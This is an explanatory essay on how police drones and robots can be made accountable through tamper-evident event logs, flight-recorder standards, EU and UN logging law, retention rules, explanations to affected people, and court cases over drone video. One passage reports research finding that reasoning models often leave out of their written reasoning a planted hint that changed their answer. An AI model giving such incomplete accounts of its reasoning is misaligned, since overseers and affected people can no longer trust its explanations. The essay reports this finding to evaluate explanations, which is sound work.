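Imagine a city that lets software launch a drone without a pilot's approval when its gunshot detector is confident enough. One evening the detector reports shots in a car park. An operator, Lee, selects a running man, Person A, for the drone to follow. The drone loses him behind a van and follows Person B, who is walking to his car. A good event record might contain these ten entries:

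| Time | Entry | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 21:14:05 | Detector reports gunfire in the north car park, confidence 0.91; audio clip saved | Whether there was an alert, and for which place |
| 21:14:07 | Launch rule 12 applies: no approval needed above 0.85. Deputy Chief Moore approved the rule | Whether a person or a rule launched the drone |
| 21:14:09 | Drone 6 takes off under automatic control, with flight software 8.2 and the map of 3 May | Which software and map it was using |
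| 21:15:20 | Drone arrives; camera detects three people | Whether there was anyone to confuse with Person A |
| 21:15:31 | Lee, using a personal key, selects Person A; match score 0.94 | Whom the operator chose |
| 21:15:58 | Person A passes behind a van; score falls to 0.41 | When the software lost him |
| 21:16:01 | Options: hover and ask Lee, or follow Person B, score 0.62. Settings allow a switch above 0.60. Software switches | Whether Lee or the software chose Person B |
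| 21:16:03 | Screen displays "target reacquired" for four seconds; Lee doesn't respond | Whether the system notified Lee |
| 21:17:10 | Lee presses stop; the drone receives the command 0.3 seconds later and is hovering by 21:17:12 | Whether the stop command worked, and how fast |
| 21:19:40 | Lee enters "wrong person"; officers had stopped Person B at 21:16:50 and have now released him | What the mistake led to |

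A flight log of the same mission would show that the drone flew to a car park, hovered, moved slowly east for 71 seconds and hovered again, but it would contain no sign of a mistake.

The decision record shows that Lee chose Person A and the software switched to Person B. The software could do this only because somebody had set the limit at 0.60. At 0.70, the drone would have hovered and asked Lee. The investigator should find out who chose that setting and whether anyone tested it. The record should name that person, as it names Moore for the launch rule, but in this example it doesn't.

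Even a record this detailed leaves much unknown. The detector's score of 0.91 doesn't prove that anyone fired a gun, though an expert could listen to the clip. The match score of 0.62 doesn't show why the software confused the two men, and it doesn't necessarily mean there was a 62 percent chance that they were the same person. The log shows that a message was on the screen but not whether Lee read it. It also wouldn't show whether a sergeant standing behind Lee said "stay on him".

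### What investigators have learned from real drones

Accident investigators have already tested the logs that police drones keep. In the most thorough example, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) examined a police drone that flew away over Poole, Dorset, in November 2020. Its report, *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), reconstructs the 11-minute flight almost second by second from the logs of the drone and its controller.

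Twenty-four seconds after takeoff, one of the drone's two batteries lost its connection. The software then limited the drone's tilt to about 15 degrees instead of 25, which reduced its top speed. The wind later rose to as much as 39 mph, well above the forecast of 24. The pilot commanded the drone to return home, but it couldn't make progress against the wind. It drifted more than 800 metres from him, lost its link and started an automatic landing when the working battery ran low. It hit the wall of a house and came to rest on an empty balcony.

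The pilot hadn't known about the tilt limit, and the user manual didn't mention it. Without the log, he might have taken the blame for failing to fly the drone home.

The log was less helpful in showing what the pilot could see. He remembered a message about a battery communication error. The manufacturer, DJI, said the message had also included an instruction to land as soon as possible, but couldn't say how long it stayed on the screen. The log also didn't show why the battery came loose. The battery worked normally in another drone afterwards, so the AAIB concluded that the pilot had probably not pushed it fully into place. In a similar case, a police drone fell onto a building in Bangor, Wales, in 2022. The data suggested that its battery had disconnected, but the AAIB couldn't tell whether someone had failed to latch it or the latch had worn out.

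Logs can also reveal mistakes in an honest witness's account. In April 2021 a police search drone drifted away from a quarry near Henley-on-Thames and was found undamaged in a playground about five kilometres away. Its pilot recalled pressing the return-to-home button once, and then once more to cancel. According to AAIB's *Parrot Anafi USA* (2021), the log contained five presses. It also showed that the pilot had not tried to steer the drone back manually, and that the drone had never acquired a GPS signal. Without one, it had no stored home position to return to. The log could not show how well the pilot could see the drone through the mist.

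In August 2021, a drone flown by York Regional Police hit a Cessna landing near Toronto. Nobody was hurt. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A21O0069* used the drone's memory card to determine its exact position, hovering on the runway's approach path. The more important facts came from people, including that the pilot hadn't asked for permission to fly there because a possibly armed man was nearby and the matter seemed urgent. The officer who was supposed to watch the drone had spent much of the flight watching its video on a television, because nobody had explained the job to him.

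One record was missing in that case because York police had asked DJI to unlock their drones, and DJI had agreed. DJI's software normally makes a pilot confirm that they have authorisation before taking off near an airport, but on the unlocked drones this prompt never appeared. If it had, the pilot would have had to either stop or falsely confirm that they had authorisation, which would have left a record.

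Some accidents get much less attention. On 2 August 2025 a police drone in Sheerness, Kent, hit a telegraph cable while taking off and then struck a member of the public, whose injured hand needed hospital treatment. The AAIB (2026) gave the accident a short "record-only" entry. According to the entry, the pilot hadn't identified the cable during a rapid deployment. Such entries rest wholly or largely on what the pilot reports, and the AAIB says it can't assure their accuracy.

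DroneXL's *AAIB's "Record-Only" Kent Police Drone Crash Investigation Raises Troubling Questions* (2026) suggests poor training, poor pre-flight checks or pressure to launch quickly as possible reasons for this. A flight log couldn't show which of these it was, because the drone would take off the same way in each case. The dispatch order and the pre-flight checklist, if recorded, might show which it was.

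The person hurt in Sheerness was a child, according to the BBC's *Inquiry after child hurt in police drone crash*. The police watchdog for England and Wales is conducting a separate investigation, its first into a police drone injuring a civilian, and has served a misconduct notice on a special inspector. Its investigation may therefore establish more than the AAIB's entry does.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

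In a dispute, the other side may suspect that the police changed the log afterwards. A hash chain can make the log tamper-evident, meaning that someone who checks it can detect a later change. It relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. Even a slight change to the data will almost certainly produce a different code.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from that entry and the previous code together:

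h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, h_i is its code, H is the hash function, and the two vertical bars mean "joined end to end". The first entry uses an agreed starting code, h_0.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are 256 bits long. A simplified version could use the three match scores from the car park, 94, 41 and 62, as the entries and start with the code 07. Each new code is the remainder after writing the previous code in front of the entry and dividing the resulting number by 97. Suppose somebody changes 41 to 81 to hide the moment when the software lost Person A.

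| Entry | Original calculation | Original code | Calculation after the change | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0794 ÷ 97 | 18 | 0794 ÷ 97 | 18 |
| 41, changed to 81 | 1841 ÷ 97 | 95 | 1881 ÷ 97 | 38 |
| 62 | 9562 ÷ 97 | 56 | 3862 ÷ 97 | 79 |

The altered entry no longer matches its stored code of 95, so an auditor who repeats the calculation will notice. The alteration also affects every later code, including the last one, even though nobody changed the last entry.

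However, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the codes as well. The sequence 18, 38, 79 is a valid chain, so an auditor who had only the altered log would find nothing wrong. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the remaining codes, 18 and 95, still match their entries.

Depositing the latest code with someone outside the agency, such as a court or an inspector general, solves both problems. If the inspector general holds the code 56, a log whose last code is 79 or 95 is not the original. The code reveals almost nothing about the video or the people in it, so sharing it poses little risk to privacy.

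However, if the drone in the car park sent out a code only after landing, someone could first rewrite the log of the whole flight. If it sent one every ten seconds, at most the last ten seconds of the log would be open to change at any moment. If it lost its link, it would have to store its codes and send them later.

Lodging the code outside doesn't help if the robot wrote a false entry. After the battery in Poole lost its connection, its recorded charge stayed at 97 percent for the rest of the flight, although it was supplying no power. A hash chain would have preserved that false reading. This matters in court because UK common law presumes that a machine producing data was working properly, according to *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues. A person who wants to challenge the data needs to hire an expert,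 which is expensive.

A chain also can't reveal an event that the robot never recorded. Numbering the entries and writing one every second, even when nothing happens, would reveal if somebody had switched off the recorder. It wouldn't reveal the sergeant's remark to Lee, or the authorisation prompt that York police had removed, because the software wasn't programmed to log either.

### The ethical black box

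In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an "ethical black box" because, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), "it would be unethical not to have one". The recorder would store what the robot sensed, what its motors did and what its software decided, ideally with reasons. Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder couldn't affect the robot's behaviour.

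The proposal is for social robots, which Winfield and colleagues take broadly to mean robots that work among people, so a patrol robot in a station would count. They say they learned of one accident, in which a security robot in a shopping mall bruised a child's leg, only because a national newspaper reported it.

They also use an invented accident to show how investigators would use the recorder. An elderly woman falls at home, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors and that its own sensors were producing bad data. It contains no entry for the fall, because the robot never detected it. The recorder also doesn't show why the data was bad. Investigators learn the likely reason by interviewing the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot down with disinfectant every week.

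*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers still had to work out what the recorder should store, how often and for how long, and how to protect people's privacy. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) answered some of these questions with a first draft of a free and open standard.

The draft defines three kinds of record. The first identifies the robot and must include its manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person. The second keeps track of what the recorder contains. The third holds the robot's operating data, with fields for motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, text commands, and a numbered decision with a reason. One sample entry shows a wheeled robot turning left and lists "obstacle detected" as the reason. Another shows a person sending the command "Halt".

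The draft's format is sensible and includes a field for decisions, which flight logs lack. But the draft makes that field optional, along with those for camera images, human commands, the operator's name and the robot's version number. A robot could comply by recording little more than the time. A legislature using the draft for police robots would need to make all of these fields compulsory.

The suggested recording intervals are also too long for a drone. The draft proposes recording movements every two seconds and camera images every ten, or less often. A drone flying at 30 mph covers about 27 metres in two seconds. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries. One of the draft's examples stores 400 entries. At one entry every two seconds, a recorder of that size would fill up in under 14 minutes, so the entries about an incident would be overwritten before a complaint arrived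 the next morning.

Each entry in the draft carries a checksum, a short code for detecting errors. Winfield and colleagues specify a non-cryptographic one, which can catch accidental damage but not a deliberate change, since whoever edits the entry can easily calculate a new checksum. The entries aren't chained together either. The draft's sample log shows why order matters, because a "Run" command stamped 08:40:27 appears between entries stamped 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is surely a copying error, but in a real inquiry a lawyer could use an error like it to cast doubt on the whole log.

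### The recorder in automated cars

Car makers already have to fit something similar. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can stay in lane without the driver steering, requires a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, lists the regulation among the UN rules that are compulsory in the EU.

The recorder helps establish whether the person or the system was driving. According to a UN framework document quoted by Doherty (2021), the data should show the cause of a crash and the status of both the system and the driver. Under the *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts these rules, such a recorder stores the time whenever the system turns on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or resorts to a fallback. In a collision or similar event, it also records a continuous series of data on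 the car's movements and from its sensors.

Police robots could use the first part of this almost unchanged. A drone's recorder would note each time the pilot took over or handed back control, and each time the drone left its approved area or lost its link. The second part would transfer less well, because a car can detect a collision from the jolt, but a drone that follows the wrong man flies normally. A recorder that saved detailed data only after a jolt would have kept nothing about the car park. For a police robot, the triggers should include every change of target, every override and every complaint that arrives while the data still exists.

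According to the UNECE, a UN working party agreed in 2022 that people could use data from the car recorder for questions of liability, but that this wasn't the recorder's primary goal. The UNECE also records that by 2026 the successor guidance had moved into the annexes of a broader regulation on automated driving, and that Sweden asked whether Regulation 157 would change to match.

The public seems to support such rules. Salvini and colleagues describe a survey about an imaginary case in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl, Molly, with no witnesses. Of those who answered, 73 percent expected the law to ban driving software that couldn't recall the details of a collision. A patrol robot in an empty station at night could also injure someone without witnesses.

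### What EU law requires police to log

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor how it works.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 sets no such list for software that sends a drone to an emergency call, although that software would probably be high-risk too. A provider could argue that it only had to log faults and dispatches, not who approved the dispatches.

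Technical standards may fill this gap. The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* (2026) has separate sections on the events to log for each of the Act's purposes. Like the Act, it has a special section for remote biometric identification, which covers the people involved in reviewing results. Its drafters could usefully extend that requirement to dispatch software.

*Article 25 Logging* of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data, requires police to log each time they collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in an automated system. When someone consults or discloses the data, the log must make it possible to establish when and why, and as far as possible who did it and who received the data.

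This would be valuable if an officer looked up drone footage of a former partner, but it wouldn't explain why the drone had followed that person. The directive requires a justification when police consult or disclose the footage, but not when the drone collects it. It also limits the use of these access logs to self-monitoring, data security, criminal proceedings and checking that the processing was lawful. A bystander who sued for damages might therefore have trouble using them, though the limit doesn't apply to the robot's own event record.

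When a European police drone chooses its own path while following someone, neither the AI Act nor the directive requires a record of why it chose that path, unless the drone also uses biometrics. From December 2027 the AI Act will require logs from the software that dispatched the drone, and the directive already requires logs of who watches the footage.

### Who keeps the log

The agency that flies a robot usually holds the evidence about it. After the collision near Toronto, York police officers who were already there searched for the pieces of their own drone and recovered most of them. There is no sign that they did anything improper, but the organisation whose conduct was in question was the first to handle the main evidence.

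Manufacturers have a different kind of control, because they may be the only people who can interpret the data. In the Henley case, the AAIB relied on the manufacturer's analysis of the log, although the manufacturer had an interest in showing its drone wasn't at fault. In the Poole case, the AAIB sent DJI follow-up questions in July 2021, and DJI hadn't answered all of them by December, despite several reminders. AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210, anniversary statement* (2021) attributes the length of the investigation to such delays. DJI said it had since developed new processes to respond faster.

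A city has the most influence over a manufacturer before it buys the drones. It could require the company to publish its log format, supply software that reads it, and answer official investigators within a fixed time. Car regulators are moving in this direction. According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, authorised parties should be able to retrieve a car's data in a secure and standardised format under the emerging UN rules.

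The agency will need a working copy of the log to run its drones and train its staff. It should also send a second, encrypted copy to an outside body soon after each flight. If that costs too much, it should at least lodge the latest hash with that body, since a hash is only a few bytes long. The hash can be used to prove whether a log is genuine, but a log that has disappeared can be replaced only from a second copy.

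Access is harder to settle because investigators have different purposes. Air accident investigators try to prevent the next accident, and they keep their work separate from questions of blame so that people will speak openly, without fear of punishment. The Canadian report states that it isn't for use in legal or disciplinary proceedings. But someone injured by a police robot may need to prove whose fault it was. A reasonable compromise is to protect what witnesses tell safety investigators but give courts and police watchdogs the machine's log, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak.

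### How long to keep it, and bystanders' privacy

The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is often too short. In England an injured person normally has three years to sue for negligence, and for a child the three years start at 18, so the child hurt in Sheerness could in principle bring a claim many years from now.

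Keeping everything for that long would also mean keeping a drone's footage of many people who have nothing to do with the call. Yang and colleagues say that data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary, applies to robots' logs much as it does to other AI systems.

Some rules protect privacy by preventing a full record from being made. Under UN Regulation 160, as published by EUR-Lex, crash recorders in cars do not record the car's location, information about the driver, or the date and time of the crash. Such records suit general research on car safety, but a police robot's record would be almost useless without those details.

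Kent Police record drone video only when there is a policing need. Otherwise, the operator can watch the live picture, but nothing is saved. This protects bystanders, such as people in their gardens, better than a promise to delete the video later, but as with the Los Angeles drones, there may be no video of an accident.

It makes more sense to keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The ten written entries from the car park would fit on a page and needn't identify anybody except Lee and Moore, so the police could keep those entries for as long as anyone might sue. They could delete most of the video within weeks and keep only the minute or two around any change of target, override, injury or complaint.

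Police can delete video without breaking the hash chain if the software stores each clip separately and puts only its hash in the log. The chain still proves that the clip existed. If Person B's lawyer obtained a copy before the deletion, anyone can check it against the hash.

This arrangement works only if Person B asks for the clip before the police delete it. The officers who stopped him might not have mentioned the drone, and someone the drone only followed might never have noticed it.

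## Whether explanations help people contest a robot's action

Person B might hear about the drone from a neighbour or see it mentioned in the police report. The information that would help him depends on what he is trying to do. While the drone is still overhead, he needs to know whose it is and what it is about to do. If he complains about the stop, he needs the reason the drone followed him and the evidence for it. If he goes to court, his lawyer's expert will want the records, and perhaps the code, to test how often the software mistakes one man for another. Police could meet any one of these needs without meeting the others.

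### Knowing what a robot is about to do

Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, imagine a tired person walking home alone at night with a ground robot behind them. The robot's software keeps it at a constant, safe distance, which makes it look like a stalker. Then it speeds up to overtake. American law generally lets people use proportionate force when they reasonably believe they are about to be hurt, even if they are mistaken. Zhu and colleagues argue that the walker could be justified in destroying the robot, because it is only property. A truthful explanation the next morning would come too late to prevent this.

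People usually signal their intentions by how they move. In *Rowe v. United States*, the Supreme Court treated a man's step back after kicking someone as a sign that he had left the fight. Robots have no such conventions yet, and copying human ones may not work. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but a person more when the person approached slowly.

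A spoken "passing on your left" and a police phone number painted on a patrol robot's side would probably help people more than a detailed account of its route planning. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, note that people often have to ask a robot what it is doing. They usually don't need to ask each other, because they share the same kind of body and background knowledge.

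A drone's actions are harder to question because the drone is further away. FAA rules require most drones to broadcast an identification number and their position, which a phone app can pick up, but only the FAA and authorised agencies can look up the owner. Chula Vista publishes a summary of each call along with its flight maps, and offers reports that can be used to answer questions such as "Why did a drone fly over my house?" This works well for a resident who wonders about a noise, because it gives the reason for the flight, but it doesn't explain why the drone turned towards a particular person.

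### Records, contrasts and stories

Police could explain the drone's switch to Person B in several ways:

- **A record:** "Person A's match score fell to 0.41. Person B's was 0.62. The settings allow a switch above 0.60."
- **A contrast:** "The drone followed you and not the third man in the car park because your score was 0.62 and his was 0.38."
- **A story:** "The drone followed a man whose clothing and direction of travel matched the suspect's."

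Anyone with the event record can check both it and a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason a robot acted on one person and not another. The contrastive explanation is often easier to use, because people who ask "why me?" usually mean "why me and not him?" Engineers can also produce one by rerunning the software with a single detail changed. If a drone followed a man, for example, they can change the colour of his jacket and see whether the drone would still have followed him.

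If a language model writes the explanation of a robot's action afterwards from the video, without the tracker's scores, the explanation may be true, but the model might have written the same sentence if the tracker had locked on to a shadow. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) argues that an institution's explanation should be a record of the reasoning as it happened, not a later summary. That is a sensible rule for police robots too, although Seck tested the idea on only 11 insurance appeals.

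Even an accurate explanation can answer the wrong question. Sakai and Nagai distinguish between two kinds of "why" question, "how come?" and "what for?" The explanation "to keep the suspect in view" tells Person B the purpose of the drone's action, but he wants to know how it came to treat him as the suspect.

Tools made for engineers can also mislead other people. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that a map of the image areas that most influenced the software doesn't show how the software used them (cited in Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022, *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*). Such a map could highlight Person B's jacket whether the match was good or bad.

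### How often an explanation leaves out the real reason

Researchers can test whether a language model's explanation includes what influenced its answer by planting a reason and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note pointing to one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

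Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The result still shows that a model can write pages of plausible reasoning and leave out what determined its answer. A robot that turns camera images directly into movement might produce no written reasoning. A separate model would then have to write the explanation, which would be even less connected to what caused the movement.

A police department could run a similar test before buying a drone. It could change one detail in a recorded scene, see whether the drone's path changed, and check whether the explanation mentioned that detail. If the drone's explanations usually failed this test, they shouldn't be used as evidence.

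### What explanations do to the people who receive them

Edmonds and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Two Explanations*, showed 150 students videos of a robot opening medicine bottles. Some students also saw a live display of the robot's planned steps or of the forces on its gripper, while others read a text summary. The live displays increased trust more than the text did. The explanations students trusted most did not always reflect the parts of the system that contributed most to the robot's success.

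In *'Just Like I Thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested AI recommendations on 124 Dutch police officers. Adding explanations had no detectable effect on the officers' trust. Officers tended to follow recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. An officer who reviews Person B's complaint and already thinks the stop was reasonable may therefore accept the drone's match score without looking at the explanation.

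Both experiments mainly measured trust, which isn't what someone contesting a decision needs. A better experiment would show people both correct and mistaken robot actions, with different kinds of explanation, and count how many of the mistakes they found.

### Can explanations shift the blame?

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations given after a decision can undermine accountability. People blame others partly for acting on bad reasons, so giving reasons for software's decisions can make the software seem blameworthy, especially if the explanation also makes it seem capable and deliberate. People then overlook the developers who built it.

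They also think an explanation can make the affected person seem responsible. If a rejected applicant hears that a higher income would have got them the loan, the outcome may seem to have been in their control all along. The problem is worse with police robots. "The drone would not have followed you if you had stood still" might be accurate, but it sounds like a reprimand and diverts attention from whoever decided that the drone should follow people who run.

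Lima and colleagues support this with earlier research, including a finding that people blamed AI systems making bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. But that research doesn't show that an explanation adds to the blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha later tested the effect of explainability in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), with three studies and 1,153 participants. Whether an AI system was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users.

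That is fairly strong evidence against the first part of the argument, at least for people reading about invented cases. It weakens the second part less, because that part depends on what an explanation includes. Designers and police choose the wording, and they have an obvious interest in leaving themselves out. Lima and colleagues recommend that explanations shouldn't emphasise the machine's role as an agent, and that developers should test them on the people who will receive them. For a police robot, requiring every explanation to name the human choices behind the act would also help. Besides his own score, Person B should hear that the department allowed a switch at 0.60 and who approved that setting.

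### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in some decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies only if the organisation using the AI based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects, or affect the person in a similarly significant way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

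The Article 86 right to an explanation still applies when a pilot clicks to approve the action, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output. The bigger obstacle is the Act's list of high-risk systems, which probably covers dispatch software but not software that follows people without using biometrics. In a European city, Person B could perhaps ask why a drone came to the car park, if he could show that its arrival affected him enough, but Article 86 probably wouldn't let him ask why it followed him. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* adds that other EU laws and national laws can restrict the right.

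When the right begins is also unclear. The omnibus postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so the postponement doesn't obviously apply to it. But section 1 contains the rules on which systems are high-risk, and police could argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can use the right.

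Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires EU countries to prohibit police decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to have a human intervene. The directive mentions explaining the decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding.

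The word "solely" excludes most of what police robots do today. Officers stopped Person B, so a human made that decision, even if the officers only walked to where the drone was hovering. In *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) saw the same problem in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs private security robots and most other uses of personal data outside law enforcement. An organisation that keeps a person involved for safety may deprive the public of the law's safeguards by doing so.

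### Is a robot's movement a decision?

The GDPR's examples of automated decisions are online credit applications and recruitment. Wachter and colleagues thought it unclear whether a robot's behaviour would have the "legal" or "significant" effects that the law requires. The most sensible test is how the robot's movement affects someone. If a patrol robot blocks a station exit and no operator is involved, a man who can't leave is affected at least as much as someone whose credit application fails. A drone's swerve around a mast would not meet this test because it isn't a decision about anyone.

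A 2023 ruling on credit scores may help. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Person B's lawyer could argue that the drone's switch was the real decision and the officers merely acted on it. The argument would be much more persuasive if the department's records showed that officers nearly always stopped whomever the drone followed.

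Lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc thought opinion was moving towards recognising one, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that it does, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company must explain intelligibly how it actually used a person's data to reach the result. If it claims that some of this information is a trade secret, it must still give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests. The ruling doesn't bind police under their separate directive, but it offers a good procedure for drone software.

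### Getting the code in an American court

US law gives people no general right to an explanation, so those who challenge a robot's action mostly depend on discovery, in which each side in a court case obtains evidence from the other. Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to evidence held by the prosecution that would help their defence.

Manufacturers may reply that their code is a trade secret. Courts have disagreed about whether to order disclosure, even for the same product, the DNA analysis program TrueAllele. A California appeals court let its maker withhold the source code from a murder defendant in 2015 (*People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*), while a New Jersey appeals court ordered access in 2021 under a protective order that limited who could see it (*State v. Pickett*). The New Jersey approach is better because a defendant shouldn't have to take the manufacturer's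 word that the code works, and an expert can test it without revealing it to competitors.

Many disputes won't require examining the code. Person B can see from the video that he and Person A are different men. The message "target reacquired" is harder to contest because it is the software's conclusion, and no lawyer can cross-examine software. Federal evidence rules let a party prove such output by showing that the system produces accurate results. In August 2025, federal rule-makers published a draft Rule 707, which would hold machine output to the standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it. A drone's match scores would illustrate the need for this rule.

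### The fight over Chula Vista's drone video

People who aren't in a lawsuit have to rely on public records laws. In April 2021 Arturo Castañares, a journalist, asked Chula Vista's police for all the video from their drone flights that March. The city released flight data and other documents but no video. It argued that every video was an investigative record, and a trial judge agreed.

In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), the California Court of Appeal rejected that blanket rule and divided drone video into three categories. Video in an investigatory file is exempt from disclosure. So is video from a flight to find out whether someone has broken the law, even if police never opened a file. Video from a purely factual inquiry, such as a flight to look for a mountain lion, a water leak or a stranded motorist, is not automatically exempt. To withhold that video on public-interest grounds,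 the city must show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

The city's main practical objection was the time needed to blur faces and private gardens. Its witness said each hour of video took 20 hours to redact, so the month's 92 hours would take one person 229 working days. A narrow request looks manageable at that rate, because the 537 clips averaged about ten minutes and redacting one would take roughly three and a half hours.

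When the case returned to the trial court, the city sorted 356 videos. It put 298 in investigatory files, 51 in the second category and seven in the third, according to *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025) in La Prensa San Diego, which Castañares publishes. The city still wanted to withhold all 356. Castañares disputed 37, and in May 2025 the judge watched those and ordered the city to release 25, some with faces and addresses blurred.

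Chula Vista asked the California Supreme Court to review that ruling, but the court refused for a second time to hear the city's case, StateScoop reported. In October 2025 a judge ordered the city to pay $499,114 in legal fees, according to DroneXL (2025). The award should make other California cities more cautious about refusing every request.

*Castañares* helps journalists and auditors, but it does little for someone like Person B. Police sent the drone to investigate a possible crime, so its video would be exempt under the first or second category. People with the strongest personal reason to see a video often can't get it under this law. They would need to sue, face a charge, or persuade the department to show it to them.

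### When the drone may have broken the law

A person who obtains the video may argue that police had no right to record it. Courts often exclude illegally obtained evidence from criminal trials, but less often from civil cases. In Michigan, Long Lake Township suspected Todd and Heather Maxon of keeping too many junk cars on their land. It hired a contractor, who photographed the property by drone without a warrant three times in 2017 and 2018. The township then sued to make the Maxons comply with its zoning rules.

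An appeals court first ruled that the flights violated the Fourth Amendment, but the Michigan Supreme Court set that decision aside. In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* (2024), it unanimously allowed the photographs without deciding whether the flights were illegal. It held that courts may not exclude evidence from a civil case that enforces zoning or nuisance rules and asks only for future compliance. The court reasoned that exclusion would do little to deter police misconduct and would require judges to ignore a continuing violation.

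The Maxons' lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2024) rightly complain that the ruling removes officials' incentive to respect the Fourth Amendment in such cases. A township that can use the pictures with or without a warrant has little reason to ask for one. But the ruling binds only Michigan's courts, and it concerns orders about future conduct. A homeowner facing a fine could argue that *Maxon* doesn't apply, because a fine punishes something a person has already done.

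California may be more receptive to such challenges. DroneXL (2025) points to *People v. Cook*, a 1985 ruling under the state constitution against warrantless aerial surveillance of private homes. The ACLU has used the ruling in a lawsuit against Sonoma County's drone inspections. In 2023, the county used nearly half of its flights to look for building and other code violations unrelated to cannabis, the programme's original target (DroneXL, 2025).

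### Contesting one drone-based citation

Fireworks fines in California show how much an ordinary person can do to contest drone evidence. Pilots fly these drones, so the disputes are about what the video proves, not about autonomous actions. Voice of OC's *The Aftermath of 4th of July Fireworks in Cities Across OC* (2026) reports that Santa Ana issued 107 drone-based citations of $1,000 each around the 2026 holiday. In 2025, the small city of Stanton fined 18 property owners a total of $929,000, including $300,000 for one man. All 18 appealed, according to KFI AM 640's *Stanton Residents Appeal $1M in Fireworks Fines* (2025).

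The details vary between cities, but a homeowner who receives such a citation would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Ask for a hearing in time.** The City of Lakewood's *Fireworks Citations* page allows 15 days from the date of the citation. A citation can also arrive late. After one Fourth of July, Sacramento planned to send its citations by the end of the month, according to Abridged's *Drones and surveillance tools capture illegal fireworks incidents in Sacramento area*. By then a neighbour's doorbell camera might already have erased the only other video.

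2. **Pay the deposit.** Lakewood requires the full amount of the fine before the hearing. Some people will give up here, whatever the video shows. Citrus Heights, near Sacramento, helps people get a hearing without paying part of the fine first, as the Citrus Heights Messenger's *Firework Citations Down in 2026* (2026) reports.

3. **Get the whole video and the flight log.** The city has to present some evidence, but it may show only a short clip. Under *Castañares* it could refuse a public records request for the rest, and these hearings usually have no court-style discovery. In the $300,000 case, the city alleged 300 fireworks between 6:52 and 10:10 p.m., according to a news report in a City of Santa Ana file. That is one every 40 seconds for more than three hours, longer than most small drones can fly on one battery. The owner would want to know whether the city had video for the whole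 period, and who or what did the counting.

4. **Dispute the facts.** The homeowner could argue that the fireworks came from next door. In Sacramento, firefighters also film from vehicles, and the city matches that video to addresses with Google Maps, as Abridged reports. That could produce mistakes between adjoining gardens. But "it wasn't me" is no defence in Stanton, where an ordinance makes owners liable whoever lit the fireworks. The man with the $300,000 fine said he wasn't home, and under the ordinance this wouldn't matter even if he could prove it.

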